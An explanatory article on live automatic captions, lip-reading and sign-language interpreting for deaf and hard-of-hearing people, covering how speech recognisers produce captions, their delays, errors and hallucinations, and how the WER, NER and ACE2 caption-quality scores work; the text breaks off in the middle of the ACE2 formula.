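# Live AI captions, lip-reading aids and human interpreters for deaf and hard-of-hearing people

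## Deaf and hard-of-hearing people, lip-reading and the main communication services

Deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) people have any degree of hearing loss and may mainly sign, speak, read or combine these. They follow what hearing people say through hearing aids, cochlear implants (devices that stimulate the auditory nerve directly), lip-reading, live text, and interpreters who translate between speech and a sign language. Until about ten years ago, trained people produced most live text. Automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text, has since taken over a growing share of that work, and hospitals, schools, employers and governments now have to decide whether it can also replace interpreters.

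Deaf people differ in what they need to follow a conversation. A doctor in a surgical mask might tell a deaf patient that her blood pressure is too high, name a drug, explain when to take it and ask what other medicines she uses.

If the patient grew up with American Sign Language (ASL) and uses it at home, she needs an interpreter to turn the doctor's English into ASL and her ASL into spoken English. Captions would show her the doctor's words in English but wouldn't translate her signed answers for the doctor. She might still want captions as well as the interpreter, so that she can see the drug's name written down and recognise it on the box.

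A man who has been deaf since infancy, and who speaks and lip-reads but never learned to sign, would not understand an ASL interpreter. At a medical appointment, he needs to see the doctor's mouth and to have text for speech he can't read from the lips. He can reply by speaking if the doctor can understand him.

A 78-year-old woman whose hearing has faded over ten years hears the intonation of a sentence but misses the consonants. A quiet room, a working hearing aid and a clear view of the speaker's face would help her most, along with text to check what she only partly heard. She may not think of herself as deaf or know that she can ask for captions.

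Hughes, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the Role of Medical Caption Technology to Support Physician-Patient Communication* that signers in the United States often get an interpreter, because clinics have a routine for booking one, while people who rely on spoken English are less likely to get captions or listening devices. The second group is large. Some 48 million Americans have a degree of hearing loss, and one in three people over 65 has a disabling one. Hughes and her colleagues staged appointments similar to the one above. Ten deaf and hard-of-hearing adults, eight of whom lip-read at least some of the time, talked to medical students who played masked doctors, while two tablets propped back to back showed both sides the same automatic captions. Participants trusted the captions in 26 of 29 ratings, although the software got 13 to 23 of every hundred words wrong. One said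 that following the masked doctor without text would have been "extremely difficult". The study recruited only people who preferred spoken English, so it doesn't show how well captions would serve ASL users.

Real people also fit these types less neatly than the example suggests. Thompson, Waller and colleagues warn in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) against treating DHH people as "a monolith". On their own team of eight, seven are DHH and seven are fluent in ASL, but several wear hearing aids or implants and listen to the sound while watching videos, and several use spoken English every day.

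### What a lip-reader can and cannot see

Lip-reading, or speechreading, means understanding speech from the visible movements of the speaker's mouth and face. Its basic difficulty is that many speech sounds differ in ways that can't be seen. The words "pat", "bat" and "mat" look alike because the speaker starts each one by closing and opening the lips. "P" differs from "b" mainly in when the vocal folds start to vibrate, and "m" differs from both because air passes through the nose. Researchers group sounds that lip-readers regularly confuse into visemes, and /p, b, m/ is the standard example. Sounds made at the back of the mouth, such as "k" and "g", are even harder to see. A patient guide from the University of California, San Francisco, estimates that only 30 to 40 per cent of English speech sounds are clearly visible on the lips.

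Lip-readers use context to fill in words they miss, which can produce a fluent but wrong sentence. Bernstein and Liebenthal (2014), in *Neural pathways for visual speech perception*, give the example of a silent talker who said "Why should I get up so early in the morning?" and a viewer who typed "Watch what I'm doing in the morning". In the experiment they describe, viewers also rated their confidence in each answer, and tended to be less confident the further the answer was from what the talker had said (a correlation of −0.63 for deaf viewers and −0.51 for hearing ones). A lip-reader's confidence is therefore a useful but only a rough sign of whether a guess is wrong.

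Visemes limit lip-reading less rigidly than many accounts suggest. The "t" in "beat" looks like the "d" in "bead", but the vowel before the "d" lasts longer, and a viewer can see how long the mouth stays open. Bernstein and Liebenthal report a test in which viewers saw pairs of spoken words that differed only in sounds from the same viseme, and chose which of the two matched a written word. Deaf participants were right 80 to 100 per cent of the time, and hearing participants with above-average lip-reading were right 65 to 80 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Choosing between two words is very different from following a conversation, though, where a word could be one of thousands.

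How easily a word can be lip-read depends partly on how many other words look like it. *Speechreading in Deaf Adults with Cochlear Implants* (Pimperton, Ralph-Lewis and MacSweeney, 2017) reports a test in which 15 deaf adults with implants and 61 hearing adults watched 123 silent clips of single words. In the deaf group, 87 per cent recognised "rabbit", which has few look-alikes, as did 77 per cent of the hearing group, but nobody in either group recognised "mat".

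Lip-reading depends on a good view of the speaker's face. Backlighting turns the face into a silhouette, distance makes the mouth look smaller, a turned head hides half of it and a beard can cover the lips. *How do face masks impact communication amongst deaf/HoH people?* also lists an unfamiliar accent, unclear mouth patterns and little awareness of deafness among the causes of failed communication. Masks, which *Comparison of Prototype Transparent Mask, Opaque Mask, and No Mask* calls "a fixture in healthcare" long after the height of the pandemic, hide the mouth completely. They also muffle the voice, but *Impact of visual mouth image presentation on speech perception in noise* (Schneider, Stöver and Weissgerber, 2026) cites earlier measurements and attributes most of the harm to the hidden mouth and little to the muffling. A transparent mask restores part of the view.

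### How well people lip-read

In a 2007 study, Edward Auer and Lynne Bernstein tested how well 112 adults deaf since before the age of four and 220 hearing adults could lip-read silent sentences. Pimperton and colleagues report that the deaf group identified 43.55 per cent of the words and the hearing group 18.57 per cent. Early deafness is therefore associated with much better lip-reading, but the average early-deaf adult still misses more than half the words.

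Individual lip-reading scores vary widely around the averages. In an earlier sentence test that Bernstein and Liebenthal describe, deaf people scored anywhere from zero to more than 85 per cent of words, and hearing people from zero to 75. Some hearing people therefore lip-read far better than the average deaf person, and some deaf people can hardly lip-read at all. A receptionist who knows only that a patient is deaf can't reliably tell whether he can lip-read the doctor.

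Averages vary across later studies, partly because the tasks differed in difficulty. Schneider and colleagues found that 12 cochlear implant users lip-read 51 per cent of words, with individual scores from 0 to 80 per cent, against 28 per cent for 13 hearing adults. Their sentences all followed one pattern, with ten possible words in each position, which makes the task much easier than following open conversation. Limited options also made lip-reading easier in *Influence of linguistic properties and hearing impairment on visual speech perception skills* (2022), in which Suess, Hauswald and colleagues tested 170 German speakers, most of them hearing. Participants recognised 68 per cent of two-digit numbers, 34 per cent of single words and 15 per cent of words in everyday sentences. Scores were lower for longer sentences than for short ones.

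Suess and colleagues also found that 22 participants who had been deaf since before they learned to speak did worse at lip-reading than the trend among the other participants predicted. This comparison is uncertain because the trend came mostly from people who reported mild difficulty hearing and was extended to complete deafness. Everyone also had to type their answers in German, so the test partly measured written German. Pimperton and colleagues describe a study by other researchers that required no spoken or written answers, in which 29 profoundly deaf adults outscored 29 hearing adults.

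It is less clear whether people who lose their hearing late become good lip-readers, which matters for the woman of 78. Pimperton and colleagues review Swedish work that found no advantage over hearing adults, and French work that found an advantage even in eight people deaf for less than a year. *Multisensory assessment for hearing phenotypes* reports that hearing-aid users lip-read significantly worse than people with normal hearing, while implant users did best. In *Lip-Reading*, Battista, Collesei and colleagues (2025) conclude that older adults depend more on lip-reading as their hearing fades, even though their skill at it declines, perhaps because working memory and processing speed also decline.

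Lip-reading tests without sound understate how much seeing a speaker's face helps people with some hearing. When Schneider and colleagues added video of the speaker to the sound, implant users could follow speech at a signal-to-noise ratio 3.5 decibels lower, and hearing listeners at one 1.6 decibels lower. However, the implant users reported hardly any drop in effort. Silent tests are also easier than everyday conversation in one respect, because they have no interruptions and, as Battista and colleagues point out, most use clear speakers and isolated words or sentences.

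### Sign languages and written English

Sign languages are full languages with their own vocabulary and grammar, and American Sign Language (ASL) is not a signed form of English. In ASL, a signer can assign a person to a point in space and refer back to them by pointing there, and raised eyebrows can turn a statement into a yes-or-no question. Countries that share a spoken language can have different sign languages. British and American signers, for example, cannot readily understand each other.

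Captions of spoken English are in English, which is a second language for people whose first language is ASL. Shannon Eagen, a Deaf education teacher, built a December 2026 talk around this point. The notice for the talk, PDX A11Y UX's *Captions Are Still English*, states that English is a second language "for many Deaf people". A US court case over White House briefings also concerns whether captions are enough for people who sign.

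People can be proficient in a second language. Half of Thompson's co-authors and team combined use written English as a second language, and they publish research in it. *The A.BA.CO. Project and Efforts to Optimize Access* summarises a review that found captions help deaf signing students even when sign language is also available.

Figures on deaf people's reading are often used with too little care. In American school tests of the 1990s, deaf and hard-of-hearing students of about 18 had a median reading score near the fourth-grade level, that of a hearing child of nine or ten. This figure is still cited, but half of those students scored higher, and their schooling and access to language differed from those of children now. In Britain, for instance, most children who are eligible for a cochlear implant receive one before the age of three, according to Pimperton and colleagues. The old figure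 is a reason for a hospital to ask a patient which language she prefers, but it is not a measure of how well she reads.

People who lip-read well also tend to read well. *The relative contributions of speechreading and vocabulary* cites research in which the better adult lip-readers tended to be deaf, to use spoken language and to read well. *Speechreading Ability Is Related to Phonological Awareness and Single-Word Reading* adds that deaf children who prefer spoken language tend to lip-read better. These are correlations, with many exceptions, but they make captions a less dependable fallback than they seem, because some of the people who get the least from lip-reading will also find English text the hardest to use.

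### The main services

Automatic captions are text that automatic speech recognition (ASR) software produces while the person is still speaking. The text is in the same language as the speech and conveys only what the speaker says to the reader. Often no human checks it before it appears.

In respeaking, a trained respeaker, or voice writer, listens to the speaker and repeats the words into a speech recognition program set up for that purpose, so the program has to recognise only one practised voice. The output is again one-way text in the spoken language. Thompson and colleagues list respeaking among the traditional ways of captioning live television.

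In CART (Communication Access Real-Time Translation), a trained human captioner types near-verbatim live text, commonly on a stenographic keyboard like those court reporters use. Despite the word "translation", English speech comes out as English text. CART does not voice the reader's replies. Hughes and colleagues used CART transcripts as the standard for counting the software's errors.

With C-Print, a trained operator also types what people say, but condenses it. The reader gets English text and relies on the operator's judgement about what to keep. Like CART, C-Print mainly conveys speech to the deaf person.

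In sign language interpreting, a person translates between a spoken language and a sign language. It is the only service described here that involves two languages. At a medical appointment, for example, the interpreter signs what the doctor says and speaks what the patient signs.

A transliterator shows spoken English visually, using signs or hand cues in English word order, without translating it into another language. The transliterator can also voice the deaf person's replies. Transliteration suits people who know English well and want to see its wording. Someone who thinks in ASL gets familiar signs in the order of another language. Trying to show every grammatical detail also slows communication. In Italy, a form of signing that adds a sign for each Italian word ending is too slow for general conversation.

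Cued Speech, which R. Orin Cornett devised in 1966, gives different hand cues to sounds that look alike on the lips, such as the first consonants of "pat", "bat" and "mat". The speaker, or a transliterator, makes handshapes that stand for groups of consonants and places them at positions near the mouth that stand for groups of vowels. The system conveys the spoken language itself, and it works in both directions if both people cue. *How is the McGurk effect modulated by Cued Speech* reports that deaf users of the system identified "pa" 68 per cent of the time from the lips alone and 100 per cent with cues. Their score rose from 52 to 85 per cent for "ta" and from 22 to 89 per cent for "ka", which a speaker makes at the back of the mouth. Hearing adults in the control group improved on "ka" when the hand appeared but did worse on "pa" and "ta".

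## How live automatic captions are made and where errors and delay arise

Suppose the patient tells her masked doctor that she takes meloxicam, a painkiller, for arthritis. The doctor answers, "You can't take more than fifteen milligrams of meloxicam a day." These eleven words take about four and a half seconds at the speed of an ordinary lecture, and a tablet on the desk captions them while the doctor is still speaking.

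### From the microphone to the screen

The microphone turns changes in air pressure into an electrical signal, which the tablet samples thousands of times a second. The signal contains the doctor's muffled voice, the hum of the ventilation and the echo from the walls. Software then looks for the stretches that contain speech, a step called voice activity detection. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), an overview of the field, lists this step as a requirement for live captioning, along with endpointing, or detecting when a speaker has probably finished.

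The software cuts the sound into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures each slice's energy at different frequencies. These measurements are called acoustic features. An "s", for example, has most of its energy at high frequencies, while a vowel has strong bands lower down. A neural network called the encoder then combines neighbouring slices into a more compact description. *Confucius4-R2T2* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a streaming model whose encoder outputs one set of numbers for every 80 milliseconds of sound, so a half-second word like "fifteen" would produce about six sets.

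A second network, the decoder, produces the text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next:

P(next token | sound received so far, text written so far)

The sound makes "fifteen" and "fifty" likely and "rabbit" very unlikely. The recogniser also uses the earlier text, since "milligrams" often follows a number in a sentence about taking something. This lets it recognise words despite a cough or a mumbled syllable, but can also cause it to output a plausible word that the doctor never said.

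Live captions need a streaming recogniser, which receives sound in short chunks and updates its text after each one, whereas a batch recogniser receives the whole recording before it writes anything. *Partial Rewriting for Multi-Stage ASR* (2023) gives the usual names: the provisional texts are partial results, the text at the end of the utterance is the final result, and "flicker" is a change to words that an earlier partial result already contained.

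Huang and colleagues use the sentence "I have two cats" to show how flicker arises. They fed a recogniser a little more of the recording every 80 milliseconds. After 0.48 seconds it produced "I have to", after 0.64 seconds "I have too", and after 0.80 seconds "I have two". The word "cats" appeared at 0.96 seconds. "To", "too" and "two" sound the same, so the recogniser needs the surrounding words to choose the spelling. Similarly, the tablet might show "mellow" before it shows "meloxicam". Huang and colleagues also found that new sound sometimes made the recogniser change words that were already correct.

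Developers can reduce flicker by holding text back. One method displays only the words on which two successive transcription attempts agree. Another hides the last word or two until more sound arrives. Huang and colleagues trained their model to output a "wait" token when the sound so far isn't enough to determine the next word, and the model never changes text it has released. *MeetDot* (2021), which describes a videoconferencing system with translated captions, reports that such methods make captions steadier but slower to update. *Earlybird* (2026) instead describes a small recogniser that predicts words before the speaker has finished them. Its word latency was minus 80 milliseconds on one set of 150 utterances. Because early guesses can be wrong, its developers also count how many words it retracts.

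Punctuation comes either from the decoder, which can output a comma or full stop like any other token, or from a second pass, which has the advantage of working from the finished sentence. A comma can change the meaning, since "No more than fifteen" sets a limit and "No, more than fifteen" removes it. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (Bian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a second pass. A streaming model puts provisional text on the screen at once, and when the speaker stops, a larger model processes the complete utterance and replaces that text.

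Some systems label who is speaking by comparing the current voice with voices from earlier in the conversation. A one-word answer gives them little to compare. Finally, the text appears on the display word by word or line by line, scrolling or jumping, with or without changes to words already on the screen.

### Why waiting makes captions more accurate

The clearest evidence that waiting longer reduces errors comes from tests that change only the waiting time. *VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming Technical Report* (Tu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the same Microsoft model received zero, 0.27 or 0.53 seconds of audio beyond the end of each chunk before it wrote that chunk's text. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, though for some Asian languages the tests counted characters instead. The average rate over five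 test sets was 27.2 per cent with no wait, 25.9 per cent with 0.27 seconds and 24.7 per cent with 0.53 seconds, so each extra quarter of a second removed a little over one error per hundred words.

Bian and colleagues found a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy on their company's own English recordings. Their system got 13.4 per cent of words wrong when it waited 0.4 seconds and 11.8 per cent when it had the complete utterance. *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* (2026) measures this trade-off by dividing the streaming error rate by the batch error rate, so a ratio of 1.0 means that the two are equally accurate. Bian and colleagues' figures give a ratio of about 1.14.

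Training can reduce a live recogniser's errors far more than a slightly longer wait can. Huang and colleagues started with a batch recogniser that had an average error rate of 5.2 per cent on English and Chinese tests. When they fed it sound in chunks of 0.16 seconds without retraining it, the rate rose to 21.0 per cent. After they trained it to wait when it lacked evidence, the rate was 5.8 per cent with chunks of the same length. A comparison in *Enabling Streaming User Transcription in Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Two versions of an older recogniser, FastConformer, had average error rates of 11.7 per cent with a setting of 0.08 seconds and 11.3 per cent with one of 1.12 seconds. A newer model, Nemotron-Speech, reached 7.2 per cent at 1.12 seconds, so a longer delay does not guarantee accurate captions.

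### A delay budget

Caption delay is the time between a word being spoken and appearing as text. Published "latency" figures often cover only part of this delay. For instance, Huang and colleagues' lag figures measure only how long their model waits for sound, excluding computing, queueing, network and display time.

That wait is usually the largest part of the delay. *X2Streaming-ASR* (2026) compares current open streaming models and reports mean delays between 0.40 and 0.74 seconds for most of them. The 95th percentile typically ranged from 0.72 seconds to more than one second. The paper's own model had a mean delay of less than 0.1 seconds on English.

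Computing time adds to the delay. *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* estimates the total delay as the wait for sound plus the computing time, which is the chunk's length divided by the processing speed. At a speed of 10, the computer processes ten seconds of sound in one second. Tu and colleagues measured 0.15 to 0.21 seconds of computing for each two-second chunk on a data-centre processor. If the speed falls below 1, the captions keep falling further behind, or the system has to discard sound.

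The most useful figures on network delay come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm that streams recordings to commercial services at normal speed. The leading services returned their final text 0.02 to 0.21 seconds after the end of speech. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, these times include network delay, so the network and the remaining computing together took at most 0.21 seconds. These times are shorter than the waits above because the firm usually signals that speech has ended, so the service can stop waiting for more sound. There is no such signal after a word in the middle of the doctor's sentence. Crowded clinic Wi-Fi could also be slower than the connection in the test.

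Punctuation adds no delay when the decoder outputs it along with the words. With a second pass, the corrected text arrives only after the speaker stops, at least three and a half seconds after the doctor said "You can't". Until then, the patient can read the provisional words.

A screen that refreshes 60 times a second delays captions by at most 0.02 seconds, but the display's design can delay them much longer. Huang and colleagues found that hiding the latest token until more sound arrived removed about a tenth of the errors and added a few tenths of a second of delay. If a display waits for a full line of eight words, the first word appears almost three seconds late at ordinary lecturing speed.

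| Part of the delay, for a word in mid-sentence | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Recogniser waits for more sound | 0.40–0.74 |
| Network and computing | 0.02–0.21 |
| Screen refresh | up to 0.02 |
| **Total for word-by-word captions** | **about 0.4–1.0** |
| Extra if the display hides the latest token | a few tenths |
| Extra if the display waits for a line of eight words | up to 2.8 |

The total is an estimate because it combines measurements of different systems. Some settings are faster, and Bian and colleagues report that words appeared on the screen less than 0.3 seconds after the speaker finished saying them.

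Speaker labels can take much longer to appear than the words. Tu and colleagues' model adds them after an expected 2.0 seconds, excluding computing and network time. It processes audio in 2.9-second chunks, so a word waits on average half that time for its chunk to end, then another 0.5 seconds while the model takes in extra audio. The researchers measured actual delays for two commercial services, 8.2 seconds for Microsoft's Azure and 9.1 seconds for Google's. Google's service was still revising its labels tens of seconds later.

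Captions on live television are slower still. Thompson and colleagues recorded American broadcasts whose caption delays reached 7 to 12 seconds, and compared them with automatic captions that averaged a two-second delay.

### How accurate recognisers were in 2023 and are now

*Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues, 2023) is still a useful starting point because it reports a test that independent researchers ran with deaf users in mind. It compared ten commercial services and Whisper, an open model from OpenAI, on three-minute excerpts from 90 university lectures and talks. Thirty were by native English speakers, 30 were by people who spoke English as a second language and 30 were in German. The test also used 30 samples from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook readings. Two people corrected a transcript of each lecture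 to serve as the reference.

For native English speakers, the services averaged 7.0 per cent errors, from 2.9 per cent for Whisper to 20.1 per cent for Google. The average was 10.2 per cent for second-language speakers and 15.3 per cent for German. Error rates on single English recordings ranged from zero to 53.8 per cent, and no service was best on every recording. The error rate was 10.9 per cent for streaming and 9.4 per cent for batch recognition.

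These were fairly easy conditions. Kuhn and colleagues chose excerpts in which one person spoke without interruption into a decent microphone, and left out native speakers with strong accents. When counting errors, they ignored capital letters, punctuation and differences such as "forty-two" and "42". Including these would have raised the average error rate over all the recordings from 10.2 to 21.8 per cent, so two published error rates may differ only because researchers counted errors differently.

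By June 2026 the best streaming services made fewer errors than most batch services had made in Kuhn and colleagues' test, although on different recordings. Artificial Analysis tested the streaming services on about eight hours of English: requests to voice assistants, speeches in the European Parliament and company earnings calls. Cartesia's Ink-2 and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime each got 3.6 per cent of words wrong, while Soniox, the cheapest service, got 11.9 per cent wrong. Final text was on average only 0.7 percentage points more accurate than the first partial text after the end of speech. Some services improved much more, and one service's error rate fell from 9.6 to 5.3 per cent. Batch recognition was still more accurate. ElevenLabs' batch model, Scribe v2, had an error rate of 2.3 per cent in an earlier Artificial Analysis test, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google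 dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*.

A rate of 3.6 per cent would mean about one wrong word in every two or three sentences like the doctor's, but conversations are much harder to transcribe than these recordings. Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) notes that most benchmarks use English clips shorter than 30 seconds. Tu and colleagues instead streamed up to eight minutes of continuous conversation to several current services. Their meeting recordings came from AMI, a collection in which the same discussions were recorded through headsets and through a single distant microphone. The table shows their results beside those of Artificial Analysis.

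| Streaming system | Requests, speeches and earnings calls | English conversation | Meeting, headsets | Meeting, distant microphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 3.6% | 22.8% | 31.9% | 39.8% |
| OpenAI GPT Realtime Whisper | 5.1% | 20.7% | 29.6% | 43.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live | – | 8.4% | 19.9% | 27.2% |
| Microsoft VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming | – | 8.4% | 19.8% | 29.8% |

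The same service can therefore get as few as one word in 28 wrong, or as many as two in five. The meeting figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Artificial Analysis dropped the distant-microphone recordings from its benchmark because the reference transcripts had faults, which can make correct captions count as errors. Huang and colleagues, also using AMI recordings, found error rates of 8 to 24 per cent for a different set of streaming systems. Tu and colleagues also developed one of the systems they compared. Even so, the error rates of 13 to 23 per cent that Hughes and colleagues found in staged appointments with masked doctors are much closer to the results for conversations than to the headline 3.6 per cent.

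Errors also depend on the subject of the speech. 3Play Media, a captioning company, tested eight recognisers and a general language model on 205 hours of recorded material. Pearson (2025) reports in *3Play Media Releases Annual Study, Finds ASR Technology Showing Signs of Plateau* that sport had three times as many errors as the best-recognised industries, and attributes this to noise, unscripted speech, names and unusual ways of saying numbers. The company sells human-checked captions, so it has an interest in the study's conclusion that human review remains essential.

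### The errors and what causes them

If the captions dropped the "t" from "can't", they would reverse the doctor's advice to "You can take more than fifteen milligrams of meloxicam a day." In quick speech, the "t" at the end of "can't" runs into the "t" of "take", and the mask muffles what is left. Both versions are grammatical, so the preceding words don't help the decoder much. WER counts the lost negation as one wrong word in eleven, the same as "the day" for "a day". None of the benchmarks above counts lost negations separately, so they don't show how often this happens.

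Captioning software can mistake "fifteen" for "fifty" when the surrounding words fit either number, because the two words differ mainly in stress and in the final "n". It can make a different error later, when it turns spoken numbers into digits. "One fifty" might mean a dose of 150, a price of 1.50 or a time of 1:50.

Proper names cause errors because most of them appear rarely or never in a decoder's training data, and a common word that sounds similar gets a higher probability. Even when a recogniser identifies the sound correctly, it can choose the wrong spelling. In one of Bian and colleagues' examples, the recogniser wrote the Chinese name Zhang Guisheng with the wrong character for "gui". Their system recognised 62 per cent of the personal names in a difficult internal test, and 99 per cent when they supplied a list of likely names in advance. Two other systems rose from 32 to 83 per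 cent and from 37 to 95 per cent.

Specialist terms go wrong for the same reason. The drug name "meloxicam", for example, might come out as "mellow cam". Bian and colleagues report that "unigram", a term from linguistics, became "unique" and the abbreviation "TCC" became "GGC". Their system avoided both mistakes when it could use text from earlier in the session that contained the terms. Word lists helped less in Kuhn and colleagues' test. They lowered the average error rate only from 8.6 to 8.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, but some names and technical terms appeared in the transcripts only when the researchers had supplied the list. A clinic that loads its drug names into the software may therefore prevent its most serious mistakes even if the error rate barely changes.

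When people talk at the same time, the microphone combines their voices into one signal, which the decoder turns into a single line of text. If the doctor says "Take one a day" while a nurse asks "Any allergies?", the patient may read "Take one any allergies a day", or only one of the two sentences. Tu and colleagues report that their model handles short overlaps but performs worse when several people talk over each other for a long time.

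Captions without speaker labels can mislead a reader even if every word is right. Suppose the doctor asks a colleague, "Should we double the dose?" and the colleague replies, "No, leave it." Without labels, the patient can't tell who decided what, or whether the question was meant for her. Live labels are also less reliable than those in a finished transcript. On the headset meetings, Google's service had a word error rate of 23 per cent. When Tu and colleagues also counted words labelled with the wrong speaker as errors, the rate was 71 per cent with the labels first shown and 40 per cent with the final, revised labels.

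Noise and distance degrade the audio before recognition begins. A fan can hide quiet consonants, so "take it with food" might become "take it with you". Moving the microphone away from the speaker makes the voice weaker relative to the room's noise and mixes each sound with echoes of the one before. In the meetings above, switching from headsets to the distant microphone raised the error rate by 7 to 14 percentage points, depending on the system. A cheap clip-on microphone may therefore help more than a better recogniser.

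Accented speech may be clear but differ from most of the speech in the training data. A doctor whose first language is Spanish may pronounce "pill" with a longer vowel, and the caption may read "Take one peel a day". All eleven services in Kuhn and colleagues' test made more errors with second-language speakers than with native speakers, but the gap ranged from 0.4 percentage points for Whisper to 8 for Google. In a 2020 study that Kuhn and colleagues cite, recognisers made almost twice as many errors with Black American speakers as with white ones. Deaf people's speech poses a related and often greater difficulty.

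Live captions sometimes omit a whole passage. If a doctor says "Keep taking it" and then lowers her voice to add "unless you feel dizzy", voice activity detection may classify the last words as background noise and not pass them to the recogniser. A broken connection or an overloaded processor can have the same effect. The decoder can also skip speech that reaches it. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes "catastrophic deletion", in which a recogniser built on a language model leaves out most of what someone said. The remaining captions can still read well, so a patient who sees "Keep taking it" has no sign that a condition followed.

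### Hallucination

A speech recogniser hallucinates when it produces fluent text that doesn't correspond to anything anyone said. For example, a tablet might show "Thank you" while a doctor silently reads her notes. Showing "fifty" when someone said "fifteen" is an ordinary error, because the words sound alike.

Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, attribute hallucinations to a loss of grounding, in which the sound no longer guides the text enough and the decoder continues with words that usually follow one another. To find where this can happen, they switched off parts of the encoder in two recognisers. Skipping the last block changed the output for almost every utterance, while skipping blocks in the middle made little difference. This locates a weak point but doesn't explain everything that triggers a hallucination in ordinary use.

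A 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues drew wide attention to invented text in automatic transcripts. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the study found material with no basis in the recording in about 1 per cent of Whisper's transcriptions. Roughly 38 per cent of those cases, or about four transcriptions in a thousand, were potentially harmful or misleading. Invented text was more common in recordings with long pauses, which often occur when a doctor examines someone or looks something up.

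A later paper, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), tested Whisper about 300,000 times on sounds without speech. Whisper produced text in 40.3 per cent of the runs, and in 9 per cent of those cases it repeated a word or phrase in a loop. These figures come from recordings with no speech, so they don't predict how often Whisper invents text during a conversation.

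Hallucination also occurs during real speech and in other recognisers. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) paid annotators to check seven models' transcripts of 3,611 clips from earnings calls. All seven models had low error rates on the Open ASR Leaderboard in June 2025, but they hallucinated on 21 to 44 per cent of the clips. The researchers had picked clips on which the models disagreed, so everyday rates should be much lower. Ten stock phrases per model, typically "you", "thank you" and "okay", made up about half of the invented text. But even for the better recognisers, a language model rated more than a quarter of the hallucinations as severe, meaning that they contradicted or changed what the speaker had said.

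Recognisers built on large language models bring further risks. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested two of them and found few hallucinations in parliamentary speeches but rates of up to 20 per cent in noisier telephone calls. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking* adds that such models may translate speech or follow spoken instructions instead of transcribing them. If the doctor said "List your symptoms", a model could in principle output a list of symptoms. Short audio chunks can make hallucination worse. Huang and colleagues' original batch model hallucinated so badly on chunks of 0.16 seconds, with no text held back, that they could not calculate a meaningful error rate.

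Developers can lower the risk of hallucinations by removing silence and noise before recognition and by training models to output nothing when nobody speaks. Pearson reports that Whisper X, a modified version of Whisper, showed none of the hallucinations that 3Play Media had seen in two original versions. Detecting the remaining hallucinations automatically is harder. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tried on Whisper found 59 per cent of the hallucinated transcripts, and almost half of the transcripts it flagged contained no hallucination. Error rates are also an unreliable sign, because some hallucinations occurred in transcripts with a WER of only about 6 per cent.

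## How caption quality is measured and whether the scores match readers' experience

A score that only counts mistakes can rate a caption that reverses the speaker's meaning above one that preserves it. Suppose a pharmacist tells a deaf customer, "You should not take the tablets with grapefruit juice." One captioning service drops only the word "not", which reverses the advice. Another drops "the" and writes "tablet" for "tablets", so it scores worse even though its caption still gives the right advice.

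Buyers and regulators need a way to compare caption services, and most of the debate is about three scores: word error rate, NER and ACE2.

### How the three scores work

Word error rate (WER) is the simplest:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of wrong, missing and added words (substitutions, deletions and insertions), and N is the number of words spoken. Software can calculate the rate once somebody has prepared a correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100 per cent, because captions can contain any number of added words. The usual method removes punctuation, speaker names and notes such as "[laughter]" before counting.

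The NER score, whose letters stand for number, edition and recognition, came out of European work on respeaking. Trained assessors compare the captions with the recording and grade each error by hand:

NER score = (N − E − R) / N × 100

Here N is the number of words in the captions, not the number spoken. E is the total deduction for edition errors, in which a captioner left out or reworded something that mattered. R is the total for recognition errors, such as "flour" for "flower". Harmless paraphrases and dropped "ums" cost nothing. GALMA's *Respeaking*, a guide from a media accessibility research group at the University of Vigo in Spain, gives the deductions:

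- 0.25 for a minor error, which a reader can recognise as a mistake and read past
- 0.5 for a standard error, which confuses the reader or loses an idea without creating a false one
- 1 for a serious error, which creates a new, false meaning that looks correct

The usual pass mark is 98. Applied to the pharmacist's nine words, the two scores rank the captions in opposite orders:

| Caption | WER | NER deduction | NER score |
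|---|---|---|---|
| You should take the tablets with grapefruit juice | 1/9 = 11% | one serious error: 1 | (8 − 1)/8 = 87.5 |
| You should not take tablet with grapefruit juice | 2/9 = 22% | two minor errors: 0.5 | (8 − 0.5)/8 = 93.8 |

Both captions fall below 98 because a single error weighs heavily in an eight-word text. Assessors normally score several minutes at a time.

ACE2 is meant to judge the severity of caption errors without a human assessor. It is the second version of a score that Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions for People who are Deaf*, designed for automatic captions in business meetings. The software scores each error on two factors. The first is how hard the correct word would be to guess from its neighbours. Most readers can fill the gap in "The ___ was barking at the mailman", but nobody can fill the one in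 "The meeting is scheduled on ___", so an error there does more damage. The second is how far the wrong word is in meaning from the right one, which the software estimates from how similarly people use the two words in large collections of text. On this factor, "request" for "requested" counts as a small error and "launch" for "college" as a large one.

A dropped word leaves nothing to compare. The 2017 version therefore used the word's length instead, at 0.05 per letter, which gives "not" and "the" the same value of 0.15. It then combined the two measures, with a weight of 65 per cent on unpredictability and 35 per cent on distance, and based the sentence's score on its worst error:

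ACE = largest error impact / (log N − log n)

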